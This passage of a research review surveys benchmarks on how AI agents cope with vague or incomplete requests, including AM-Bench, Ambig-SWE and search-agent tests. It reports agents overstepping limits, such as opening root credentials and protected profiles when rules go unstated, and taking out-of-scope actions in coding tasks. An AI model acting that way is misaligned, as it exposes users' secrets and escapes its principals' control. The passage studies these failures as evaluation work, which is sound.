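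The same table shows that whether a variant counts as "outcome-critical" depends on the model used to sort the variants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the variants that GPT-5.2 failed in every attempt. In the cases it solved, an agent could recover the missing detail somehow, whether by searching the code, guessing well or remembering the fix.

Benchmark builders can reasonably choose the mix of variants. A test of asking needs plenty of outcome-critical variants, to show whether an agent asks when it has to, and plenty of benign ones, to show whether it asks unnecessarily. The mix becomes a problem only when readers take the average drop as an estimate of how much vague requests reduce agents' success in everyday use.

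It is unclear whether the selection raises or lowers scores. On TheAgentCompany, the 215 candidates left after the new-task check were 68% outcome-critical, 25% divergent and 7% benign. The team kept every benign candidate but only some of the others, so the final mix is 47%, 35% and 18%. With the original proportions, Claude Opus 4.5 would have averaged about 21% instead of 32%. But the original candidates don't represent ordinary requests either, because the team favoured removing details that looked critical and hard to guess, while people often leave out details because the answer seems obvious to them.

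Estimating the drop in scores for everyday use would require knowing the share of real requests in each class, which the chat logs don't show. Until someone measures that share, the scores by class are more useful than the averages. They support the narrower finding that strong models of early 2026 mostly failed when a missing detail was both necessary and hard to recover, and lost little when it was unnecessary or easy to recover.

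### Shorter briefs for professional work

All of LHAW's scores come from automatic checks that expect one result, so part of each drop could come from sensible work that the checks reject. An OpenAI experiment in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using human graders. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. A typical task asks for a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Experts from the same occupation compare unlabeled work from the model and a professional, and choose the better one.

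The normal briefs are detailed, and graders rated 89% of those in the public set of 220 tasks as well specified. For the experiment, the team shortened the briefs to an average of 42% of their original length by cutting hints about where to find certain data in the attached files, advice on how to approach the problem, and details of the expected format. GPT-5 then attempted the tasks, and human experts graded the results.

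GPT-5 did worse with the shorter briefs, and Patwardhan and colleagues report that it struggled in particular to work out the context. This is useful support for LHAW because the graders could accept any good result, including one the brief's writer hadn't thought of. But the professional whose work served as the comparison knew the full context, so a model could still lose for choosing a format that a fuller brief would have excluded.

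The shortened briefs also differ from LHAW's variants in what they leave out. A hint about where to find a number in an attached file saves time, but an expert could find the number without it. Under the definition in Ambig-SWE, a brief that lacks only such hints is not underspecified. Some of GPT-5's loss may therefore reflect weak searching and planning.

The experiment is better evidence that scores fall when details are removed than of how far they fall. It covers one model and an earlier version of the task set, so its win rates are not comparable with the benchmark's main results. In the original paper, the best model matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. A later conference poster on *GDPval*, also by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, reports about 74% for the best model at that time. Both figures come from the full briefs, so they don't show whether newer models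 have become better at working from short ones.

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) uses short requests from the start. Its 130 tasks have requests averaging 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, against 337 for GDPval's public set. The shortest healthcare request asks only for "a brief document" about a case for "the upcoming M&M", a hospital's morbidity and mortality meeting, where staff review cases that went badly. The agent gets a folder of files, about 20 on average for a healthcare task and 26 for a finance task, and is told to infer what it needs from them without asking for clarification. Reviewers checked that the files were sufficient.

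The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% of its healthcare attempts and 23.9% of its finance attempts. The tasks exist only in a short version, so these scores can't be used to measure how much brevity lowers performance. Much of the difficulty comes from the pass rule, which requires an attempt to meet every criterion, and the median task has about 50. When Finley and colleagues counted attempts that met 90% of the criteria, the model's scores rose to 62.4% in healthcare and 58.3% in finance.

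Fully specifying some of these tasks would defeat their purpose. In one, a colleague asks whether anything should stop a new client's fund reports from going out that day. The files show that someone entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. A more complete request would mention this error, but that would give the agent the main finding. LHAW starts from complete instructions and removes details, which suits tasks where the user knows the missing detail. This method has no obvious equivalent for tasks where the user is asking because they don't know.

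## Which missing details do the most harm?

Pu and colleagues found that the most harmful kind of missing detail in LHAW variants differed between benchmarks. On MCP-Atlas, four of the five models scored lowest when a constraint was missing, while on SWE-Bench Pro every model scored lowest when a goal was missing. AM-Bench allows a cleaner comparison because Huang and colleagues applied every kind of gap to every task and scored finishing the work separately from keeping to the user's limits. Agents mostly failed to finish when the goal was unclear, but when the limits were unstated they finished as often as before and broke rules the user would have set.

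### One task in seven versions

Huang and colleagues adapted 28 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 20 from Harness-Bench, a benchmark for comparing harnesses. The tasks range from setting directory permissions to transcribing audio and scheduling meetings. Each has a fully specified version and six variants, in which the goal, context or constraints are either ambiguous or missing. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the variants and the team reviewed them.

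The agent works through a small set of tools built for each task. Some do the work, some lead to a different goal or the wrong data, and some open protected information. Unlike LHAW's variants, the variants here change the tools' descriptions as well as the request. In a sales-report task, the full request names the tool that holds the authoritative data. With ambiguous context, the request mentions only "available task sources", and the tool's description no longer identifies its data as authoritative. With missing context, the request also omits the submission tool and the names of the output files. The agent can reach neighbouring and archived data in all three versions.

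The team ran five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses (Codex, OpenClaw, NanoBot and NullClaw). Each combination attempted all seven versions of the 48 tasks three times, for a total of 20,160 runs, or 2,880 per version. Each run had a five-minute limit. Agents could ask the user questions but never received a reply.

Each run gets two yes-or-no marks, one for completion and one for compliance. A run is complete if it produces the right output and follows the prescribed steps, and compliant if its log shows no breach of the constraints in the fully specified version. It succeeds only if it earns both marks. The checks are the same for all seven versions, so they include rules and steps that are missing from a vague request.

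To complete a task, an agent must follow the prescribed steps as well as produce acceptable output. In one log-analysis run, GPT-5.6 Sol's report passed the output checks, but the run failed because the agent hadn't listed the available tools and had called a preview dashboard. A user would probably have accepted that report. Some of the drop in completion on vague requests may therefore come from skipped steps rather than faulty results.

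### Unfinished work and broken rules

The table gives averages over all 20 combinations of model and harness. Tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, largely determine what a run costs.

| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
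| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

Removing the goal reduced completion the most. Agents seldom broke a rule in these runs, largely because they did so little, and 80.0% of the runs ended with the task unfinished and no rules broken. The median run used fewer tokens than with full information (58,400 against 74,300), but the top tenth by token use used at least 288,900, up from 195,200. About four in five of those top-tenth runs still didn't finish, so long searches for the goal seldom succeeded. Tests of embodied agents, which plan physical actions, gave similar results. In *VagueBench* (2026), removing information about the objects involved often left the agent with no valid plan.

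Missing context also lowered completion substantially, while ambiguous context increased token use the most, by 69% over the full version. Ambiguous context gives agents several plausible sources to compare, which takes work. GLM-5.3 running in Codex called a tool with distracting data in 75.3% of runs with ambiguous context and 1.2% of runs with full information. Agents used fewer tokens with missing context than with ambiguous context, but they also completed less.

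Missing constraints had almost no effect on how often agents completed tasks, but success fell to zero because every completed run had broken a rule. For example, GLM-5.3 in Codex created a cloud storage bucket in all three attempts with full information and in all three with the constraints missing. It opened an account profile and a packet of root credentials, which normally give full control of an account, only when the constraints were missing.

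The best reason to call missing constraints the most harmful gap is that the user would get the same bucket either way. A user whose report never arrives knows that something went wrong, but one who gets a correct report has little reason to check what else the agent opened. Reading a credential file, unlike deleting the wrong database, leaves no visible damage. The success rates are weaker evidence. Averaged over the ambiguous and missing forms, success was lowest for constraints, at 16.8%, compared with 18.7% for goals and 23.6% for context, but ambiguous constraints had the highest success of any vague version.

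In AM-Bench, missing details lowered success more than ambiguous ones for all three kinds of gap. In Pu and colleagues' LHAW trial on TheAgentCompany, vague wording did more harm than deletion. The results probably differ because the two teams removed very different amounts. An LHAW deletion takes out a phrase such as a colour code. An AM-Bench request with a missing goal may not specify any deliverable, while the ambiguous version still gives a hint of one.

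### The best system depends on the request

The models that did best with full information did worst on the vague versions.

| Model | Success, fully specified | Success, average of the six variants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9% | 24.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% |

The top three are within two points of each other in the first column, so their order means little. The reversal between GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 is harder to dismiss, because Sol led by 15 points with full information and trailed by about 7 without it. Someone choosing a model from an ordinary leaderboard would see only the full-information scores.

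The GPT models asked questions less often than the other three, so stopping to ask doesn't explain why they fell behind. Luna asked in 6.8% of the vague runs and Sol in 13.2%, while the others asked in 15.0% to 18.2%. Luna left work unfinished in 64.2% of the vague runs and Sol in 60.8%, compared with 51.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The best harness depended on the model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on the variants from 17.6% to 26.2% but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 24.3% to 16.2%. NanoBot had the lowest average of the four harnesses, but GLM-5.3 in NanoBot had the highest average of the 20 model-harness combinations, at 30.6%. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 4.9% in the same harness.

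Small gaps between harnesses are less reliable. Codex beat OpenClaw by 1.5 points on average, but it did better on only 24 of the 48 tasks and worse on 19. The ranking also depends on how repeated attempts are scored. On Pass@3, the measure Pu and colleagues used, Codex succeeded at least once in three attempts in 36.1% of cases and NullClaw in 28.1%. But NullClaw succeeded all three times in 12.1% of cases, compared with 9.7% for Codex, so a user who needs the same result every time might prefer NullClaw.

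### Estimating what an answer would have changed

Because nobody answers in AM-Bench, an agent that stops to ask usually fails. Huang and colleagues therefore estimate how each run would have scored if the user had replied:

J(clar) = (1 − C)J + CF

J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. C is 1 if the agent asked the user at least one question and 0 if it didn't. F is the share of successes among the three fully specified runs of the same task, model and harness. A run's score is J if the agent asked no questions and F if it asked any.

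Suppose an agent solves a task in two of three attempts with full information, so F is 2/3. With the goal missing, it asks and stops in the first attempt, guesses wrong in the second and guesses right in the third. Its observed results are 0, 0 and 1, which average 33%. The estimate replaces the first 0 with 2/3, which raises the average to 56%. The estimate can also lower a score. If the agent had asked in the third attempt and succeeded anyway, its 1 would become 2/3. GLM-5.3 in NanoBot lost 1.4 points this way on tasks with ambiguous context.

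| Variant | Runs with a question | Observed success | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

By this estimate, answers would have helped most with missing goals, because agents asked more than twice as many questions about them as about ambiguous ones. This fits Pu and colleagues' suggestion that agents notice a plain gap more easily than a vague phrase. When constraints were missing, agents asked so rarely that their questions covered only 4.2% of the failures that full information would have prevented.

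The estimate also changes how the harnesses rank. Agents in NullClaw asked a question in 26.6% of the vague runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. With replies, NullClaw's success rate would have risen from 19.9% to 36.0% and Codex's from 22.2% to 29.6%. That would have moved NullClaw from third place to first, so its observed rank is partly due to agents' questions going unanswered.

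The formula overstates the benefit of asking. It assumes that one answer restores every missing detail, so an agent that asks only about the output format gets credit as if the user had also explained which files are off limits. F comes from other runs, so the formula doesn't count the violation when an agent opens a protected file and then asks a question. The token estimate also leaves out the tokens the agent used before asking.

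Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *AppWorld-UL*, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, by giving GPT-5.5 all the hidden answers in advance. It solved 78.1% of the tasks, compared with 85.3% of the original tasks they were adapted from, partly because the changes added extra steps to some tasks. An error in the other direction is also possible, since an agent that expects a reply may ask more often than agents did in AM-Bench.

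### Breaking a rule nobody stated

When the constraints are missing, a success rate of zero looks like a fault in the test, because an agent can't obey a rule it has never seen. A meeting-scheduling task strengthens this objection. In the full version, the user forbids the agent to open protected profiles or validation packets, and the description of the packet tool warns that it exposes protected credentials. The variant with missing constraints drops both the ban and the warning. The user instead tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful" before finishing, so an agent that opens the packet is following the request.

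The instructions given to GPT-5.6 Sol allow this kind of encouragement in any task, so the meeting task is probably not the only case. The encouragement also spoils the comparison with the full version, because the two versions differ by more than a missing rule. A cleaner variant would only delete the ban. Even the ambiguous variant is partly misleading, because it still forbids "clearly credential-bearing or secret material" while the tool's description presents the packet as something the agent needs for the final submission.

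The 4.7% compliance rate therefore reflects the agents' dependence on written rules and warnings more than their carelessness. Nearly all of their restraint depended on these, as the same agents complied in 98.7% of runs when they had both. This matters to anyone deciding whether to leave credentials within an agent's reach, because users forget to state rules. Huang and colleagues advise users to state the permitted operations and data first, then the result they want, then the inputs. They didn't test this advice, but the order makes sense because agents rarely ask about limits.

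Benchmark designers may also have reason to leave limits out of a request. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that if a benchmark spells out the limits, the agent only has to match its actions to the text. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk and the only copy of a set of production credentials. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. In tests of Claude Code on 76 scenarios, removing the statement of what the user had agreed to raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6.

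Those rates are far below the 95% of runs that broke a rule in AM-Bench. They may be overestimates, because the team picked the 76 scenarios by hand, and the increase for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points in a larger and more varied set. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the comparison is loose. Much of the difference is probably because an agent tidying a folder can look inside a file before deleting it, and nobody has encouraged it to touch the credentials.

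*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) requires this kind of fairness. An unstated requirement counts only if the agent can discover it by looking around and most users would expect it. For example, a request to delete old documents to free up space implies sparing files that have no backup, and the agent can look up the backup status. Two experts check each scenario. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2 Pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. The score is low partly because the team kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. In some runs, *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) puts the rules in the work environment, where the agent can read them, and in others it puts the same rules in the user's instruction. A violation means the agent missed or ignored a rule it could have read.

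### Asking permission first

Even without a stated rule, an agent could ask before using a tool that looks sensitive. The judging rules in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) support this, since they don't accept silence, or the agent's own belief that the user "clearly wanted" a change, as authorisation. In AM-Bench's meeting task, though, the user told the agent to use whatever material appeared useful. That reads as permission, and an agent that asked anyway would be raising a point the user had just settled.

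Huang and colleagues also ran Codex with its approval step switched off, so the harness never paused for the user's consent, which is the usual occasion for asking. Such pauses seem to matter a great deal. Qu and colleagues ran the same three models in four harnesses on 500 scenarios. Agents acted out of scope in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The harnesses differ in other ways too. OpenHands still completed 74.8% of the tasks, slightly more than the other three.

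Agents can also ask for approval when someone is there to give it. In one AppWorld-UL task, the user wants to place an order for a brother who often forgets to mention items, and the money the brother sent doesn't match the total, so the agent should check before buying. The best system on such tasks, built on Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, asked every required question and completed the task 67.7% of the time. In the order task, the mismatched sums give the agent a reason to ask. The missing-constraints variant of AM-Bench's meeting task removes the equivalent clue, since the packet tool's description no longer mentions credentials. To be safe, an agent would have to ask before using almost any tool, and few users would tolerate that.

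## Do agents notice that something is missing and ask about it?

Agents in AM-Bench asked a question in 5% to 32% of runs, depending on the kind of gap in the request. Those figures count any request for relevant information, even if it didn't concern the missing detail. To ask a useful question, an agent has to notice the gap, judge that the user is the right person to ask, and choose a question the user can answer. Ambig-SWE, the shortened version of SWE-bench Verified, tests some of these steps separately. The models it tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer studies give some idea of how much behaviour has changed since.

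### The same issue in three settings

Vijayvargiya and colleagues told GPT-4o to summarise each of the 500 issues so abstractly that a coding agent couldn't solve the problem from the summary alone. On average, the summaries kept only 8.5% of the names and other specific items in the original. One summary describes a method that fails when it receives bytes instead of text, but leaves out the method's name.

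Six models then worked on the issues in the OpenHands harness, under three settings.

| Setting | What the agent receives | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The original issue and the developers' comments on it | Not possible |
| Hidden | The summary | Not possible, and the prompt doesn't mention them |
| Interaction | The summary | The prompt tells the agent to ask, in at most three rounds |

In the Interaction setting, GPT-4o plays the user. It has the original issue, the developers' comments and the paths of the files that need changing. If the agent asks about anything else, the simulated user replies that it doesn't have that information. The prompt tells the agent that the user is holding back details, because the models rarely asked questions without this instruction. Qwen 3 Coder often asked none even with it, so the team added a step in which it could only write questions.

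Every model solved the fewest issues in the Hidden setting, up to 74% more in the Interaction setting, and the most in the Full setting.

| Model | Solved in the Interaction setting | As a share of its Full result | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 89% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 55% | – | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | up to 80% | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28% | up to 80% | 3.5 |
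| DeepSeek-V2 | 7% | 59% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 54% | 2.6 |

The percentages of solved issues are approximate because they combine two sets of results that the paper reports separately, one for issues where the agent learned the file paths and one for issues where it didn't. One sentence in the paper gives 46% for Qwen 3 Coder and 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, which doesn't fit that breakdown.

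The third column is easy to misread, because reaching 80% of the Full result is different from recovering 80% of the loss. An agent that solves 50 issues in the Full setting, 30 in Hidden and 40 in Interaction has reached 80% of its Full result but recovered only half of the loss.

Asking questions didn't reduce the number of steps the agents took. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps in the Interaction setting and 65 in the Hidden setting, while Qwen 3 Coder averaged about 65 in both. In the Hidden setting, where it had only the summary, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code at length and tried several solutions. This cost so much that the team ran it on only 100 of the 500 issues.

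### Telling a summary from a complete issue

The Interaction setting can't show whether an agent notices a gap, because the prompt announces that there is one. For a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either the full issue or the summary, at random, and left it to decide whether to ask. They wrote three versions of the prompt:

- The neutral version told the agent to ask short, targeted questions if anything was unclear, and otherwise to go ahead.
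- The moderate version told it to skip questions only if it was absolutely sure that all the details were there.
- The strong version told it that success depended on having every relevant detail and that even minor ambiguities mattered.

A false positive occurs when the agent asks about a full issue, and a false negative when it doesn't ask about a summary. With equal numbers of full issues and summaries, accuracy is one minus the average of the two error rates, so an agent that never asks scores 50%. Each table cell gives the accuracy, followed by the false positive and false negative rates in brackets, all in percent.

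| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 (8, 44) | 74 (10, 42) | 89 (3, 18) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60 (0, 81) | 84 (24, 9) | 76 (36, 10) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54 (0, 97) | 57 (2, 90) | 63 (6, 66) |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 (30, 31) | 57 (8, 83) | 51 (4, 94) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48 (46, 57) | 47 (95, 9) | 52 (93, 6) |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50 (0, 100) | 50 (0, 100) | 50 (0, 100) |

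Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Claude Sonnet 4 miss fewer gaps and ask fewer needless questions. For most other models, it mainly changed how often they asked. Llama 3.1 went from asking questions on half of all issues to asking on nearly all of them, whether or not they were complete. DeepSeek-V2 asked less as the encouragement grew, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked at all.

Claude Sonnet 4 missed 44% of gaps under the neutral prompt, but this is not its default rate, because even that prompt invites questions. The Hidden setting is closer to ordinary use because its prompt doesn't mention questions, and in that setting the models worked without asking any.

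The test is easy because a summary is so much vaguer than a full issue that an agent could tell them apart at a glance, whereas a real request may lack one detail and look complete. It is also strict, because it counts only questions asked in the first three turns. An agent that read the code for ten turns and then asked a good question would count as having missed the gap. The paper justifies this limit on the grounds that models rarely recover if they don't engage early. But it also finds that the Claude Sonnet models looked through the code before asking, so some of their false negatives may be questions asked too late to count. Gaps that only show up midway through the work need a different kind of test.

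### Questions the code can't answer

To measure what the agents learned from their questions, the team converted the summary, and then the summary plus the user's answers, into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The information gained is the distance between the two:

distance = 1 − cos(P, Q)

Q is the embedding of what the agent knew before asking, and P is the embedding of what it knew afterwards. Qwen 3 Coder gained the most (0.179), but Claude Sonnet 4 gained almost as much (0.171) while asking a third fewer questions. Llama 3.1 gained the least (0.101).

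This measure treats every new fact as equally useful, so it is a poor way to judge whether the agent learned what mattered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 gained almost the same amount of information (0.136 and 0.135), yet Sonnet solved about 40% of the issues and Haiku about 28%. Haiku's lower score must come mostly from how it used the answers, or from weaker coding.

The questions show the difference more clearly. For the summary about the method that fails on bytes, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method it was and what input made it fail. The user named the method but had no example of a failing input. Another summary concerned a class that copies documentation from one part of a program to another. DeepSeek-V2 asked what the class was for and how it worked, which the agent could have found by reading the code. Llama 3.1 asked whether any workarounds were known, and the user didn't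 know. The Claude Sonnet models generally explored first and then asked about behaviour, such as what goes wrong and when, which a person reporting a bug is likely to know and the code often can't show.

Agents can also find file paths for themselves, but they learned them from the user in 9% (Claude Sonnet 3.5) to 31% (DeepSeek-V2) of issues. Qwen 3 Coder learned the paths in 19% of issues and often searched the code for them anyway, apparently following a fixed routine. It solved 52% of the issues where it learned the paths and 55% of the others. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 67% and 61%. The two groups contain different issues, so neither comparison shows how much the paths helped.

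The benefit of asking more questions shrinks fairly quickly. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tests agents that turn requests in plain language into database queries. Without instructions on how many questions to ask, these agents often stopped before they had cleared up every ambiguity. When told to ask two questions, they asked mostly about real ambiguities. When told to ask ten, they asked an average of 4.8 questions about real ambiguities, 2.9 about details that didn't matter, and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of coding tasks, adds that the answers to surplus questions can fill an agent's context with irrelevant material, which offsets what it learns.

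### Filling the gap from memory

An agent may also ask nothing because it already knows the answer. In one Ambig-SWE issue, the summary left out the rule for how a program should interpret two-digit years. Qwen 3 Coder, in the Hidden setting, cited internet standards and an old programming convention from memory. It decided that the program's cutoff year of 70 was arbitrary and wrote a correct fix without exploring much of the code.

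That could be background knowledge a good programmer has, in which case the summary wasn't missing much for this model. Or the model could have seen this fix in training, since the issues and their solutions are public. Vijayvargiya and colleagues consider both possible and think such correct assumptions may have inflated Qwen 3 Coder's Hidden score. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found GPT-5.2 recalling a parameter from public release notes, which makes the second explanation more plausible for the benchmark as a whole.

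In the detection test too, a model that remembers the fix has little reason to ask, so a low asking rate on public issues may not carry over to a company's private code, where the model has no fix to remember. Memory probably isn't the only reason Qwen 3 Coder didn't ask, though, because it didn't ask about a single summary under any of the three prompts.

### Agents that search when they should ask

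Agents that search the web can mistake a detail missing from the question for something they haven't found yet. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoBench, a set of 211 mostly Chinese questions that each take several searches to answer. The team started with questions that had a single answer and replaced a distinguishing detail with one that several candidates share. For instance, a question about a director's 1994 film might become one about a film the director made in the 1990s. Later steps depend on identifying the right film, so an early wrong guess spoils the rest of the search.

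The questions contain 463 such gaps, or about 2.2 each. In 38% of the gaps, several people or things fit the description. In 27%, the question contains a false detail. In 24%, it is unclear which version or date the user means, and in 11%, the criterion for a comparison is missing. At each step the agent can search, answer or ask. A language model plays the user and has a prepared clue for each gap that identifies the right candidate.

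Tao and colleagues ran each model with a neutral prompt that didn't mention ambiguity and with a guided prompt that told the model to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary. The table shows six of the eleven models.

| Model | Questions per task, neutral → guided | Correct final answers, neutral → guided |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.84 → 1.40 | 43.1% → 50.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.81 → 1.40 | 40.8% → 53.1% |
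| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.58 → 1.05 | 39.8% → 38.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.64 → 1.10 | 35.5% → 38.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.61 → 1.10 | 16.1% → 15.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.07 → 0.42 | 12.3% → 14.6% |

With the neutral prompt, no model averaged even one question per task. An agent that goes wrong early may never reach the later gaps, so it may not have needed 2.2 questions, but the shortfall is still large. The guided prompt roughly doubled the number of questions for most models. Averaged over the ten models with valid results for both prompts, the F1 score for detecting gaps rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, while correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. F1 combines the share of gaps an agent asked about with the share of its questions that were warranted.

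Qwen3.6-Max seldom asked questions, but 94.7% of those it asked under the neutral prompt were good, a figure based on about 15 questions in total. MiniMax M2.7 asked almost nine times as often, and its questions were worse. Tao and colleagues conclude that knowing when to ask and asking well are separate abilities. This fits the results in Ambig-SWE, where Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything and learned little.

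Across nine models and 146 gaps, agents that searched first and then asked the user got past the gap 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for agents that guessed straight away and 51.9% for agents that searched repeatedly and then guessed. Repeated searching usually means that the agent has found several candidates, so Tao and colleagues think these agents had noticed the problem but didn't ask the user about it.

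The difference between the two kinds of guessing is weak evidence because it is less than five points, some of the groups behind it contain fewer than 30 cases, and agents probably search longest on the hardest gaps. The advantage of asking is much larger and appears in every model. But it is partly built into the test, since the simulated user always has a clue that resolves the ambiguity. A real user who has forgotten the film's year may have no such clue.

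The agents often noticed false details more easily than descriptions that fit several candidates. A false detail conflicts with the search results. When a description fits three films, any of them looks plausible, and an agent that stops at the first match has no reason to suspect that there are others.

### Reports that answer a different question

Deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, also tend to carry on when a request is incomplete. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues first collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and such an agent, and picked out 203 cases in which the researcher had rephrased a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained information missing from the first, such as a time period, a technical term or what to compare.

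Wen and colleagues removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave the edited questions to DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. Nothing in the prompts suggested that a question might be incomplete. The team sorted each response into one of three groups: "Ask" if the agent stopped to ask the user; "Assume" if it pointed out the gap, stated an assumption and wrote the report anyway; and "Unaware" if it answered as if nothing were missing.

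"Unaware" was the most common group for all three agents. When they did point out a gap, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking. The label may not always be accurate, because an agent could notice a gap and not mention it. In either case, the agent guesses without telling the user.

Stating an assumption didn't lead to better reports. Compared with the reports on complete questions, quality fell further in the Assume group than in the Unaware group for three of the four ways of removing information. This doesn't mean that stating assumptions does harm, since Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may fill mild gaps sensibly without noticing them and point out only the serious ones. Stating an assumption also lets the user see, for example, that a report covers the wrong decade before relying on it, a benefit the scores don't measure.

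The reports otherwise showed few signs that information was missing. Their citations supported the claims about as often as they did for complete questions, even when the team had removed every kind of information at once, so checking the sources would not reveal the problem. But the reports covered a smaller share of the user's actual needs.

### Asking without being told to

Since Ambig-SWE, agents have gone from almost never asking unless told to, to sometimes asking, but the change is uneven and hard to quantify because the benchmarks differ. Some newer benchmarks can't measure whether agents ask without being told to. *ClarEval* (2026), for example, instructs the coding agent to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous or lacks critical details.

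Among tests of this kind, *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models. It gives agents that operate a web browser 74 tasks, such as comparing products or sending a job offer. A language model plays one of 44 invented users, rewrites the task in that person's words and answers up to five questions from the agent. On the tasks that involve finding information, only two of the nine models asked any questions in more than 5% of cases, GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%).

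Those two are among the newest models in the test, but being new doesn't explain their behaviour, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came out after GPT-6 Astra and stayed below 5%. How a developer trains its models probably matters more than release date.

Only 24% of the 609 questions the agents asked in the main experiment were about something the user had left out. When GPT-6 Astra was required to ask at least one question before acting, it complied, but this didn't give it a better idea of what it needed to know, and its score on the rewritten requests went from 0.434 to 0.421.

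A low asking rate is less of a concern here than in Ambig-SWE, because the rewritten requests often included everything the task required. These agents had more trouble carrying out stated requests than spotting unstated requirements. Among the cases where an agent scored lower on the rewritten request than on the original, Li and colleagues found that 17.1% lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user said but still got something wrong.

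AM-Bench removes information from every vague request, so not asking is harder to justify there, yet all five models asked in fewer than a fifth of the vague runs. Asking rates varied more by harness than by model. The standard deviation of average rates was 7.4 points across the four harnesses, mostly because of NullClaw, and 3.9 points across the five models. A model's asking rate therefore means little unless the harness is also reported.

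*CONTRA* (2026) tests ways of choosing which questions to ask, using coding agents built with models including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reports that methods that rely on the model's own judgment often miss necessary questions. Developers can change this behaviour in several ways, through training or a different setup.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Benchmarks test how agents respond to gaps that researchers create in requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead examined ordinary work, in about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. According to a blog post about the study by the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked questions in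 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. Most of the stops had little to do with vague requests, so the change from the models in Ambig-SWE, which hardly ever asked unprompted, may be smaller than it looks.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
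| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

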